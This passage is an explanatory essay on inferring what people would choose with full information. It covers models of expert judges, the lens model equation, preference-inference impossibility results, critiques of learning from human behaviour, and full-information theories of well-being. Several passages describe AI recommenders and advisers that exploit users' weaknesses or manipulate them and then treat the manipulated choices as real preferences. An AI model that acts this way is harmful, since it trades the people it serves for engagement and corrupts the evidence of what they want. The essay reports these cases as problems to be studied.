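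The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. The lead was small but consistent. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the psychologist they copied, and no psychologist beat their model by more than about 0.01. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still won 72 per cent of the comparisons. The task was also expected to favour experts, because many psychologists believed the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores that a weighted sum would miss.

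The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, higher than a model of a typical psychologist. A model of that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33.

### The lens model equation

The lens model equation explains both results. It treats a judgement and the outcome it concerns as two things that depend on the same cues, such as test scores. Researchers fit one linear formula to the judgements and another to the outcomes. Each judgement then divides into the part that its formula predicts and a leftover part, called the residual, and so does each outcome. The equation is:

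rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgements and outcomes.
- Rₑ is environmental predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them.
- Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the best linear formula for them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the best formula does.
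- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is above zero when the judge departs from their usual formula for reasons that bear on the outcome.

The derivation of the equation starts by rescaling the judgements and outcomes so that each has a standard deviation of 1. The predicted part of the outcomes then has a standard deviation of Rₑ, and the residual part has a standard deviation of √(1 − Rₑ²). The same holds for the judgements, with Rₛ in place of Rₑ. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, so they are also uncorrelated with either formula's predictions. Only two pairings therefore contribute to the judge's accuracy. The two predicted parts give the equation's first term, and the two residual parts give the second.

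A model of the judge has no residual, because its output depends only on the cues. Its accuracy is therefore G × Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the model's lead:

lead = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is what the model gains by applying the judge's formula consistently, and the second is what it loses by leaving out everything else the judge knew.

If a loan officer has G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.8, and her residuals are pure noise (C = 0), she scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448. Her model scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is 0.112 higher. The two square roots are about 0.714 and 0.6, and their product is about 0.428, so she matches her model when C is 0.112 ÷ 0.428, or about 0.26, and beats it when C is higher. A linear formula fitted to whether borrowers repaid would score 0.7, so copying her weights lowers the model's score by 0.14, more than the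 0.112 it gains by removing her noise.

Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of 0.08 and needed roughly 0.13 to match their models. Averaging their ratings raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89, which left the model less noise to remove and lowered the C needed to match it to about 0.09. Averaging also raised C to 0.13, above that threshold.

### How general is the result?

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected lens-model results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 works, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64. The models did well because the judges' average consistency was 0.80 and average C was only 0.05. The version published in 2008 uses 249 tasks.

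The figure of 0.64 is G × Rₑ, calculated from the same judgements that produced the models. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a proper test requires new cases, as in Goldberg's study. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier reviews for not properly correcting for flaws such as measurement error, which may have distorted their estimates. Even so, studies in many settings have found results in the same direction.

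University admissions is one of those settings. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes Dawes's earlier study of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Teachers rated 111 students on a scale from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding ones. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, while a model of the committee correlated at 0.25. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the students, because its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

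Dawes also asked whether such models succeed because they capture the expert's rule. For each of five studies, he and his colleague Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

| What people judged | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
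|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of shapes under a rule set by experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better in every study. People contributed mainly by knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded various features, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict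 survival.

These results weaken the idea that a model of a judge captures that person's own wisdom. They apply less to choices that depend on what a person wants. Whether a patient is psychotic does not depend on who is judging, so many sets of weights can work equally well. But when Joan chooses between her pension and visits to her parents, the right choice depends largely on how much weight she gives to each.

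Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers judged 74 per cent of the firms correctly and their models 72 per cent. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, because many had very lopsided distributions, and 72 per cent of the models then beat their officers. Apparently the result can depend on how carefully the researcher prepares the cues. The simplest formula, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

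### Judges and bail

Goldberg's psychologists saw only the scores that his models used, so they could not benefit from private knowledge about the patients. Bail judges can benefit from such knowledge because they see the defendant as well as the file. They decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on what they think the defendant would do if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used records from New York City to train an algorithm to predict how defendants would behave. Its predictions showed that judges released many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, although such comparisons are difficult because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released.

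Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges by training an algorithm to predict their decisions. The algorithm could not see the defendants, but its predicted decisions led to better results than the judges' real ones. The researchers concluded that the judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from private information. The judges may have been responding to their own mood or giving too much weight to a defendant's appearance, and so treating noise as useful information.

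This is stronger support for models of the judge than Goldberg's study, because the people had an advantage and still did worse. But an algorithm that learns from many judges also averages out the differences between them, as Goldberg did by pooling his psychologists, so the gain may not come entirely from removing each judge's own noise. Judges may also care about things other than the measured outcome, so some apparent mistakes may reflect different aims.

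The algorithm trained on defendants' behaviour has a more basic advantage over the one trained on judges' decisions, because it does not learn the judges' mistakes. Goldberg's data show how much this can matter. The best linear formula for predicting the actual diagnoses scored 0.46, while the typical model of a psychologist scored 0.31 and the best such model scored 0.43.

### What the model copies and what it loses

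If all the psychologists trusted a misleading score, models of their judgments would give it weight too, and so would a model of their average judgment. Goldberg quotes a warning to this effect from Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 work on personnel decisions. Combining judges doesn't remove the misconceptions they share, though it does remove the errors peculiar to each of them.

The lens model equation also doesn't measure bias that is the same in every case, because a constant error doesn't change a correlation. If every worker in a company saved exactly 3 points less than their informed choice, the correlation between actual and informed choices would still be 1.

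Discarding a person's residual can also discard something they know. Suppose the loan officer hears that a borrower's main customer is about to close, and rates the loan lower than her usual formula would. If the closure isn't among the cues, her model treats the difference as noise. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of such knowledge. The average C was 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). The models therefore outperformed their judges by less when the judges were experts or gathered their own cues.

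Low consistency alone can't show whether somebody is careless or well informed, because carelessness and good information can both make judgements depart from the formula. Researchers need the outcomes to calculate C, but Goldberg proposed his method for cases where outcomes are unavailable. He argued that if models beat judges where researchers can check, they probably do so elsewhere. This is reasonable for diagnoses, which resemble one another. Applying it to personal choices is a much bigger step, because no later test reveals the right answer. Even Goldberg's smallest models of the full group drew on about 86 judgements each, far more than most people ever make about pensions.

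### The statistical case against copying behaviour

The worry about copied mistakes also applies to AI systems that learn from large numbers of people. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to what they call forward empirical alignment, which means shaping a system before its release to match observed human behaviour. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers people rate highly.

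Some of their objections concern the data. The people developers observe may differ from those the system will serve, just as people who answer surveys differ from those who refuse. The data may also omit something important. If a savings record leaves out debts, for instance, a system may attribute a difference to age or sex when debt explains it. Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem.

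They also argue that people respond to the systems that learn from them. If an app tells Ruth she is a 3 per cent saver, she may start to think of 3 per cent as normal, and her next choice then becomes evidence for the app's prediction. Developers who treat her preferences as fixed will miss this effect.

A further objection is that people's choices can contradict one another. Someone might prefer a car to a holiday, a holiday to a new kitchen, and a new kitchen to the car. Most people accept transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Rodemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people who agree with this principle still break it, especially when there are many options. Copying such choices would reproduce people's failure to keep track of the options instead of serving their interests.

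They would rather start from explicit principles, an approach they call prescriptive alignment. In one procedure they describe, a person compares options in pairs. After each answer, the procedure fills in whatever transitivity implies and skips those questions, so the final ranking cannot be circular. This saves time but can hide mistakes. If the person accidentally says they prefer the holiday to the kitchen, the procedure may skip the question whose answer would have exposed the slip.

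Their main evidence comes from text generation, where they compare two methods of choosing each next word from the same language model, GPT-2 XL. The first method scored higher on a measure of how closely the output resembles human writing (87 to 83), and the second scored higher on a measure that rewards coherence and penalises repetition (90 to 82). Human evaluators preferred the second method, choosing it 66 per cent of the time for coherence and 59 per cent for fluency, even though its text was less like human writing by the first measure.

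That is a good argument against imitation, but a weaker one against learning from observed behaviour in general, because the evaluators' preferences are observed behaviour too. The experiment suggests that what people approve of on inspection can be a better guide than what they produce. Rodemann and colleagues also acknowledge that training on human behaviour has practical advantages. When the goal is good performance on a well-defined task, such as summarising text, it can help a small model perform as well as a larger one.

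Principles such as transitivity also leave most of the decision open. They rule out ranking Ruth's options in a circle, but they are consistent with her saving 3 per cent, 8 per cent or nothing. To advise her, a system needs evidence about Ruth herself, and her behaviour is one source.

Goldberg's models already combine the two approaches. Their weights come from a person's behaviour, but the models apply them more consistently than the person does. Because the formula gives every option a single score, it cannot rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This answers the objection about contradictory choices, but it does not help with missing variables, people who adapt to the system, or a bias that runs through all of a person's choices.

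## Can recorded choices show what someone would choose with full information?

A model of Ruth's past choices can remove her day-to-day wavering, but it still gives 3 per cent. To get 8 per cent, a system has to determine how much of her behaviour comes from what she wants and how much from mistakes. Different combinations of the two can produce exactly the same behaviour, yet lead to different choices once the person has the facts. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind may not solve it.

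### Two people who decline the same offer

A broker offers Helen and Martin the same investment in a tobacco company. It costs 40 dollars and has a 60 per cent chance of paying 100 dollars, and otherwise pays nothing. Helen wrongly believes the chance is 30 per cent. Martin knows the true chance, but he dislikes owning a stake in tobacco as much as he would dislike losing 30 dollars. Full information here means information a person could feasibly get, since anyone could look up the true odds.

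| Person | Value of accepting, as they see it | Value of accepting with the true odds | Actual choice (D) | Informed choice (D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 | 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 | Decline | Accept |
| Martin | 0.6 × 100 − 40 − 30 = −10 | 0.6 × 100 − 40 − 30 = −10 | Decline | Decline |

The broker's records show identical refusals from Helen and Martin. Raising the payout to 125 dollars would distinguish them, because Helen would value accepting at −2.5 and still decline, while Martin would value it at 5 and accept. Changing only the price would not distinguish them, because both would accept at any price below 30 dollars.

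But the records would also fit Clare, who knows the odds and values every dollar earned from tobacco at 50 cents. She therefore values a 60 per cent chance of a payout at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the payout. Helen values it the same, so the two make the same choice at every price and every payout. If Helen then learns the true odds, she accepts the original offer, while Clare still declines it.

Bayesian updating does not help here. Suppose a system considers only these two explanations, and its builders set the starting probability that Helen is misinformed at 90 per cent. After a thousand of her choices, the probability will still be 90 per cent, because Clare's tastes would lead to the same choices.

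### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation according to what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. Together these produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

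p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, and so can predict every choice perfectly. Its first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Perfect prediction therefore places no limit on what the person might want. Helen's choices could be the same whether she wants money and misjudges the odds or wants to stay poor and judges them correctly.

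This also limits what a cautious adviser can guarantee. Regret is the difference between the best result someone could have had, by their own reward function, and the result they got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever an adviser does, the regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. On this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

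- The person wants nothing and simply follows a fixed set of rules.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do whatever they in fact do.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

Any program that explains a person's behaviour must be able to generate it, and adding a few lines can turn that program into any of these three explanations. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation. A system that explained Helen's behaviour as perfectly rational would conclude that her choice error is zero and leave her misinformed.

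Even the correct explanation of someone's behaviour has an alternative that fits equally well and is almost as short. If Helen's behaviour fits "Helen wants money and pursues it imperfectly", it also fits "Helen wants to lose money and imperfectly pursues the opposite of what she wants". Written as a program, the second explanation needs only two more minus signs than the first.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could contrive a language that makes a favourite explanation the shortest. There is weaker support for the next step, Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would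 need to give the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the result in terms of entropy (H), which measures uncertainty:

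H(R, p) > H(π)

Suppose Helen's and Clare's explanations are the only candidates and are equally likely. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right, as much as in a coin toss. Both explanations predict the same choices, so there is no uncertainty about behaviour, and observing those choices cannot show which explanation is right.

### Objections to the result

People infer one another's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. For example, Gorman and Armstrong note that when someone is red in the face and shouting insults, onlookers assume that the person is angry and that this is bad. The theorem allows a system to infer wants if its builders supply assumptions of this kind.

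A more technical objection is that the arguments for the conjecture show that a sensible account of human behaviour is long, but not that it is longer than the alternatives. Every account of something so messy may be long, and the sensible one could still be the shortest. Physics seems to face the same difficulty, because anyone could replace its laws and starting conditions with a "law" that merely lists everything that happened. Physicists have still done well by preferring simple explanations.

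This is a good reason to doubt the conjecture, but a weaker reason to rule out the explanation with the two minus signs. That explanation may be only a few bits longer than the correct one, and a standard rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If it were 3 bits longer, it would still be one-eighth as probable as the correct one, which is uncomfortably high for an explanation that implies the client wants the reverse of what the adviser is recommending. A system could forecast equally well with either explanation.

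After Armstrong gave a talk on the result, Daniel Filan raised a different objection, which was that the framework counts anything that helps to produce behaviour as a preference, while the ordinary notion is richer. Armstrong agreed that the theory needs a richer notion. He thought each added piece of structure would rule out many explanations, though the pieces he had tried still left far too many. His example was a diagram of an agent in which one box holds knowledge, another holds preferences, and the two combine to produce an action. Without the labels, someone might not be able to tell which box was which.

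Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because the card odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. An observer who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to know which parts of the algorithm represent cards, Bob and winning, and these parts are not labelled in the brain.

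### What added assumptions buy

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how a few assumptions about human error can help infer preferences from choices. Its model allows for random noise and two systematic errors. People can have false beliefs, and they can be inconsistent over time because they discount rewards too steeply over short delays. In a simple version of this discounting, a reward d days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + d. A person would then choose 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55. But they would prefer 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44) to 100 dollars in 30 days (worth 3.23), so they plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on day 30.

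The model's input is the route a simulated person takes through a small town to find a meal. The model calculates how likely that route would be for many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they choose, how much they discount future rewards, and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then uses Bayesian updating to find which of these people are most probable. A person who heads for a vegetarian cafe but turns into a doughnut shop on the way probably prefers the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. A person who takes a longer route to the cafe may be avoiding the doughnuts.

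In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and took the long way to the cafe once. A model that assumes people are consistent over time gave doughnuts as the person's preference. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also chose the cafe. The margin of error for the judges includes an even split, so their answers only weakly support the model.

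In another version, a noodle shop on the long route was closed, and the walker might or might not have known. The walker may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. The model gave weight to both explanations, which is better than confidently picking one.

The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Its range of possible people includes nobody who wants the reverse of what they pursue, which rules out the absurd explanations. But if a real person made a kind of mistake outside that range, such as misreading a price, the model might treat it as a preference. Evans and colleagues also tested the model by comparing its inferences with onlookers' conclusions, though they call for better standards. Onlookers can make the same errors as the model if they share its assumptions.

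*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in commercial software. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not directly measure, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. In one example, an imaginary smart pantry learns what its owner eats. The owner has weak self-control and, as a compromise, keeps only a few small bags of Doritos in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders larger bags. Its predictions are accurate, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

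Gorman and Armstrong simulated a comparable case with a system that recommends videos. Some features of each video matched the user's tastes, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited the user's weaknesses. A system with information about both got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got users to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them better off. Two other systems started with information about only the tastes or only the weaknesses. They were equally good at getting users to watch videos, but the one that started with the weaknesses harmed users more at first. The researchers decided in advance which features counted as weaknesses, whereas a real system would have to find out whether cliffhangers exploit a particular viewer's weakness or the viewer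 simply loves them.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. They describe an audit of Facebook which found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after researchers accounted for the user's interest in them. This difference did not appear in users' answers about what they would like to see, or in Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from more deliberate choices. The feed had probably learned from people's automatic reactions, although some users may have told the researchers what sounded fair.

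A company could survey a small sample of users in this way and apply what it learned to everyone else, but it would still need a precise psychological model. Suppose the preference for one's own group is 12 points in quick clicks and 6 points in comments, and comments are halfway between clicks and full deliberation. If the decline continues in a straight line, a fully considered choice would show no preference. If it levels off, some preference would remain. The company couldn't tell from the clicks and comments which is right. Kleinberg and colleagues would accept a range of answers in such cases, since even a rough correction can help. Search engines, for instance, improved after researchers corrected for people's habit of clicking the top result.

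They define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Giving priority to deliberate choices is also a normative assumption. It is plausible for eating Doritos, but more doubtful where practice has made someone's quick reactions better than their slow ones.

### Evidence that could break the tie

The broker's easiest option is to ask people for their reasons. If Helen says she thinks the chance is 30 per cent and Martin says he dislikes tobacco, the broker learns more from those two sentences than from a long list of refusals. Stated reasons are less reliable when people don't know why they acted or would rather not say, and even the order of questions can change the answers. Regrets are also hard to interpret. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they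 had saved more. Some may have made a mistake at the time, while others may be judging with hindsight or forgetting what they would have had to give up.

Comparing choices before and after information gets closer to D*, because the researcher sees what the person does when given the facts. If Helen is told the true odds and accepts, her earlier refusal probably came from her false belief. If she still declines, she may dislike tobacco, or she may not believe the broker. She accepts only if she thinks the chance is above 40 per cent, so she must move more than a third of the way from her own estimate of 30 to the broker's 60. If she trusts the broker too little to move that far, she will decline, and her choices will look the same as Clare's.

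Her choice might also change for some other reason, such as a news story about tobacco profits. The broker can account for this by randomising who gets the information. Suppose 1,000 people have declined, 400 like Helen and 600 like Martin. The broker tells a random half the true odds and repeats the offer to everyone. About 200 of the 500 who hear the odds accept, and nobody else does. The broker can conclude that roughly 40 per cent of refusals came from misinformation, but still can't tell which of the other 500 were misinformed. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If correct odds led 100 people to start buying and another 100 to stop, total sales would stay the same.

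The redesigned court summons in New York helped to separate what people wanted from their errors. Courts had assumed that people who missed their hearings wanted to miss them. More people came once the form was clearer, so confusion must explain at least some of the missed hearings. Those who still didn't come may have been unwilling, unable to get time off work, or still confused by the form.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, one could probably tell what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand. But they point out that this already relies on many normative assumptions. One is presumably that the information changes what she believes but not what she wants. That is reasonable for a fact about odds, but less so for a moving film about smokers with lung cancer, which could both inform Helen and give her a new distaste for tobacco.

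### The stability test

Ludwig and colleagues propose a way to check whether someone has already reached their informed choice. A researcher gives further suggestions, new framings and attempts at persuasion to a small random sample of people who have used an algorithmic adviser. If someone's choice stays the same, the researcher may "in some circumstances" assume that it is the one they would make on full reflection. This is sensible because a person who has already considered the relevant facts has less reason to change their mind on hearing them again. Martin still declines after hearing the true odds, but Helen changes her mind, which shows that she had not yet reached D*.

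Stubbornness or inattention can produce the same stability. If Helen ignores the broker's figures, she passes the test even though her choice is still wrong. Suppose 40 people in 100 have reached their informed choice, and 36 of them keep it during the test. If 30 of the other 60 also keep their choices, 66 people pass, but only 36 of them (55 per cent) have reached D*.

The broker could test for stubbornness by offering a similar investment with a 95 per cent chance of paying out. Martin values it at 0.95 × 100 − 40 − 30 = 25 and accepts, while Helen sticks to her own estimate of 30 per cent and declines. But a well-informed person who dislikes tobacco by 60 dollars would also decline, so the broker still couldn't tell from Helen's refusal whether she is stubborn or strongly dislikes tobacco.

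Indifference can distort the test's results in both directions. A person who knows everything relevant and finds two pension funds equally good may switch at the slightest suggestion, even though neither choice is a mistake. Someone who doesn't care enough to read the new material will keep their original choice, whether or not it was a good one. The test may also favour people who think less, since those who weighed more features in the kidney study were less consistent.

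The test also has to distinguish new information from information that was already available. If someone changes their choice because of fresh news, such as the hiring freeze at Omar's firm, that isn't evidence that the earlier choice was poor. A change is stronger evidence when the person learns a fact that was already available, or when the researcher just lists the options in a different order.

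Persuasion is the most serious problem for an AI adviser, because the adviser may itself be the reason a person's choice is stable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how a system can show people manipulative advertisements, observe that they buy the product, and infer that they really like it. If an adviser talked Martin out of his dislike of tobacco and prepared him for every counterargument, his choice to invest in it could become very stable. Someone other than the adviser's owner should therefore run the test and choose the counterarguments. Recording people's reasons before they receive any advice would also help. Even then, a researcher would have to judge whether Martin had been manipulated or had learned something.

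Ludwig and colleagues suggest supplementing the stability test with what psychologists know about specific errors. The gambler's fallacy, for example, is the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. A doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases may be too ready to call the next one negative, so a diagnosis made after a mixture of cases is probably closer to the doctor's considered judgement. To correct the diagnosis, a system would need an estimate of how much the error grows with each case in the run. It would also need data on whether the disease was spreading locally, because a dozen positive cases might then be good evidence that the next patient has it too.

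## Is the choice of a fully informed self the right choice?

Suppose a system overcame these difficulties and could predict everyone's informed choice perfectly. It predicts that Joan, with all the relevant information and time to think, would cut her pension saving from 9 to 4 per cent of her salary. Joan could believe this and still ask why she should do it, because the better-informed Joan is imaginary and may want things that the real Joan doesn't.

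Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever their ideal adviser, or fully informed self, would want for them. If so, a perfect prediction of what the adviser would want tells us exactly what is good for that person. Otherwise, the prediction is only evidence of what is good for them, and perhaps weak evidence.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), in which a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything they could do. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, credits John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton with developing it. The idea is attractive because it allows that people can be wrong about their own good without holding them to anyone else's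 ideals.

Brandt defined a good thing as one that is rational to desire, and a rational desire as one that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Without a therapist, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect the desire and sees whether it persists. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the facts come from the science of the person's own day, publicly accessible evidence and logic.

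This is roughly full information in the feasible sense, and Loeb (1995) objects that this standard makes what is good for a person depend implausibly on when they live. A smoker in 1930 might have read all the science of the time and still wanted to smoke, but smoking was already bad for him. Feasible information is a fair standard for judging whether he chose sensibly, but not for judging what was good for him. The same applies to D* as Ludwig and colleagues define it.

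Railton (1986) uses the strict sense in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He calls the result A+. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and these are what is good for Lonnie.

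Railton asks what A+ would want for A if he were in A's place, because what A+ wants for himself may be useless to A. A+ knows everything, so he has no wish to learn more, but he may well want A to. The same distinction applies to the owner of the smart pantry, who keeps only small bags of Doritos. With perfect self-control, he could buy large bags and eat a few at a time, but he would still want his actual self to buy small ones. A system that predicted what he would buy with perfect self-control would therefore give him bad advice.

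Railton also explains why people should care what A+ wants. Someone who wants something but doubts whether it is good for them usually suspects that they don't know enough or aren't thinking clearly. Learning that they would still want it for themselves with full information would ease the doubt, and learning the opposite would strengthen it. Railton accepts that this is a fact about human psychology and that logic doesn't require this response. He also accepts that, on his account, some people's good could include things others find repulsive, because he is describing what is good for a person, not what is morally right.

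### The same fact in different forms

Velleman's objection to Brandt concerns how the person pictures the facts:

1. A person can only consider a fact in some particular form, such as a sentence, a number or a mental image.
2. The same fact can affect a person's desires differently in different forms.
3. None of these forms is the uniquely correct one.
4. So there may be no single answer to what the person would want after considering the facts.

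For example, Ruth may not mind a pension fund that charges 1 per cent a year, but may object strongly when she hears that the charge will take about 22 per cent of a sum she leaves there for 25 years. The second figure follows from the first by arithmetic. Asking her to picture the facts vividly doesn't solve the problem, because some facts are easier to picture than others. Ruth can easily imagine being poor and cold at 80, but would find it harder to picture the many small pleasures she would give up to prevent it.

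The best reply is to present the facts in many forms and count only the desires that persist across all of them, much as Ludwig and colleagues test whether a choice stays the same under new framings. If Ruth rejects the fund however she hears about the charge, the objection does not affect her case. If her answer changes with the form, the defender must accept that she has more than one informed choice.

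### Comparing whole lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the ideal adviser is unworkable. The adviser has to rank all the lives a person could lead, which requires knowing what each would be like to live. Some experiences seem impossible to know from a description, so the adviser would have to live each life. There are two ways to do this.

In the serial version, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But those memories would affect the later lives. Someone who remembered twenty years as a concert pianist could not learn what it is like to live contentedly without ever having heard a piano. In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. The adviser then has a set of verdicts from people who valued different things, and no obvious way to choose between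 them.

Rosati makes a similar argument, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Someone can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because eating either barely changes their tastes. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity is different, because appreciating each life requires being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could become both kinds of person might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

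One reply is that the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, points out that the argument assumes an adviser who never makes a mistake. A fallible adviser could compare lives two at a time and rank them roughly correctly, as people do when they choose between careers. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

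This reply helps the practical proposal more than the philosophical theory. If the adviser's verdict is what makes a life good for someone, it is hard to see how the adviser could be mistaken, because a mistake is possible only if some other fact decides what is good. Ludwig and colleagues don't need such a strong theory. They also don't need to compare whole lives, since Joan can compare saving 4 per cent with saving 9 per cent without living both lives to the end.

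Murphy (1999) suggests that a more modest information requirement might avoid all these criticisms. He quotes Sobel's view that people can value things as they do partly because of the limits that full information would remove. If so, giving a person more information may make their resulting wishes less relevant to the person they were before.

### The adviser as a stranger

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with something they care about. To understand all of someone's options, an ideal adviser may need feelings that the person lacks. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and may therefore want her to stop. But if the woman lacks that sympathy, she may not care what a more sympathetic version of herself would want. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary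 version of them loves it doesn't give them a reason to order chocolate pie.

Sobel raises the possibility that the adviser would find the actual person's life so limited as to wish that person dead. Gwern reasonably replies that this assumes an ideal adviser would have an ordinary person's reactions. Railton's version also depends on what the adviser would want in the person's place, which rules out advice that suits only the adviser.

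In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder adviser. This is a good answer for her, but not for someone without that wish.

Norlin suggests limiting full information to what the person can know. An adviser who differs from Joan only in having read her bank statements and thought for an afternoon is still much like her. Joan has more reason to follow that adviser's wishes than those of someone who has experienced every life she could lead.

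### The order in which someone learns the facts

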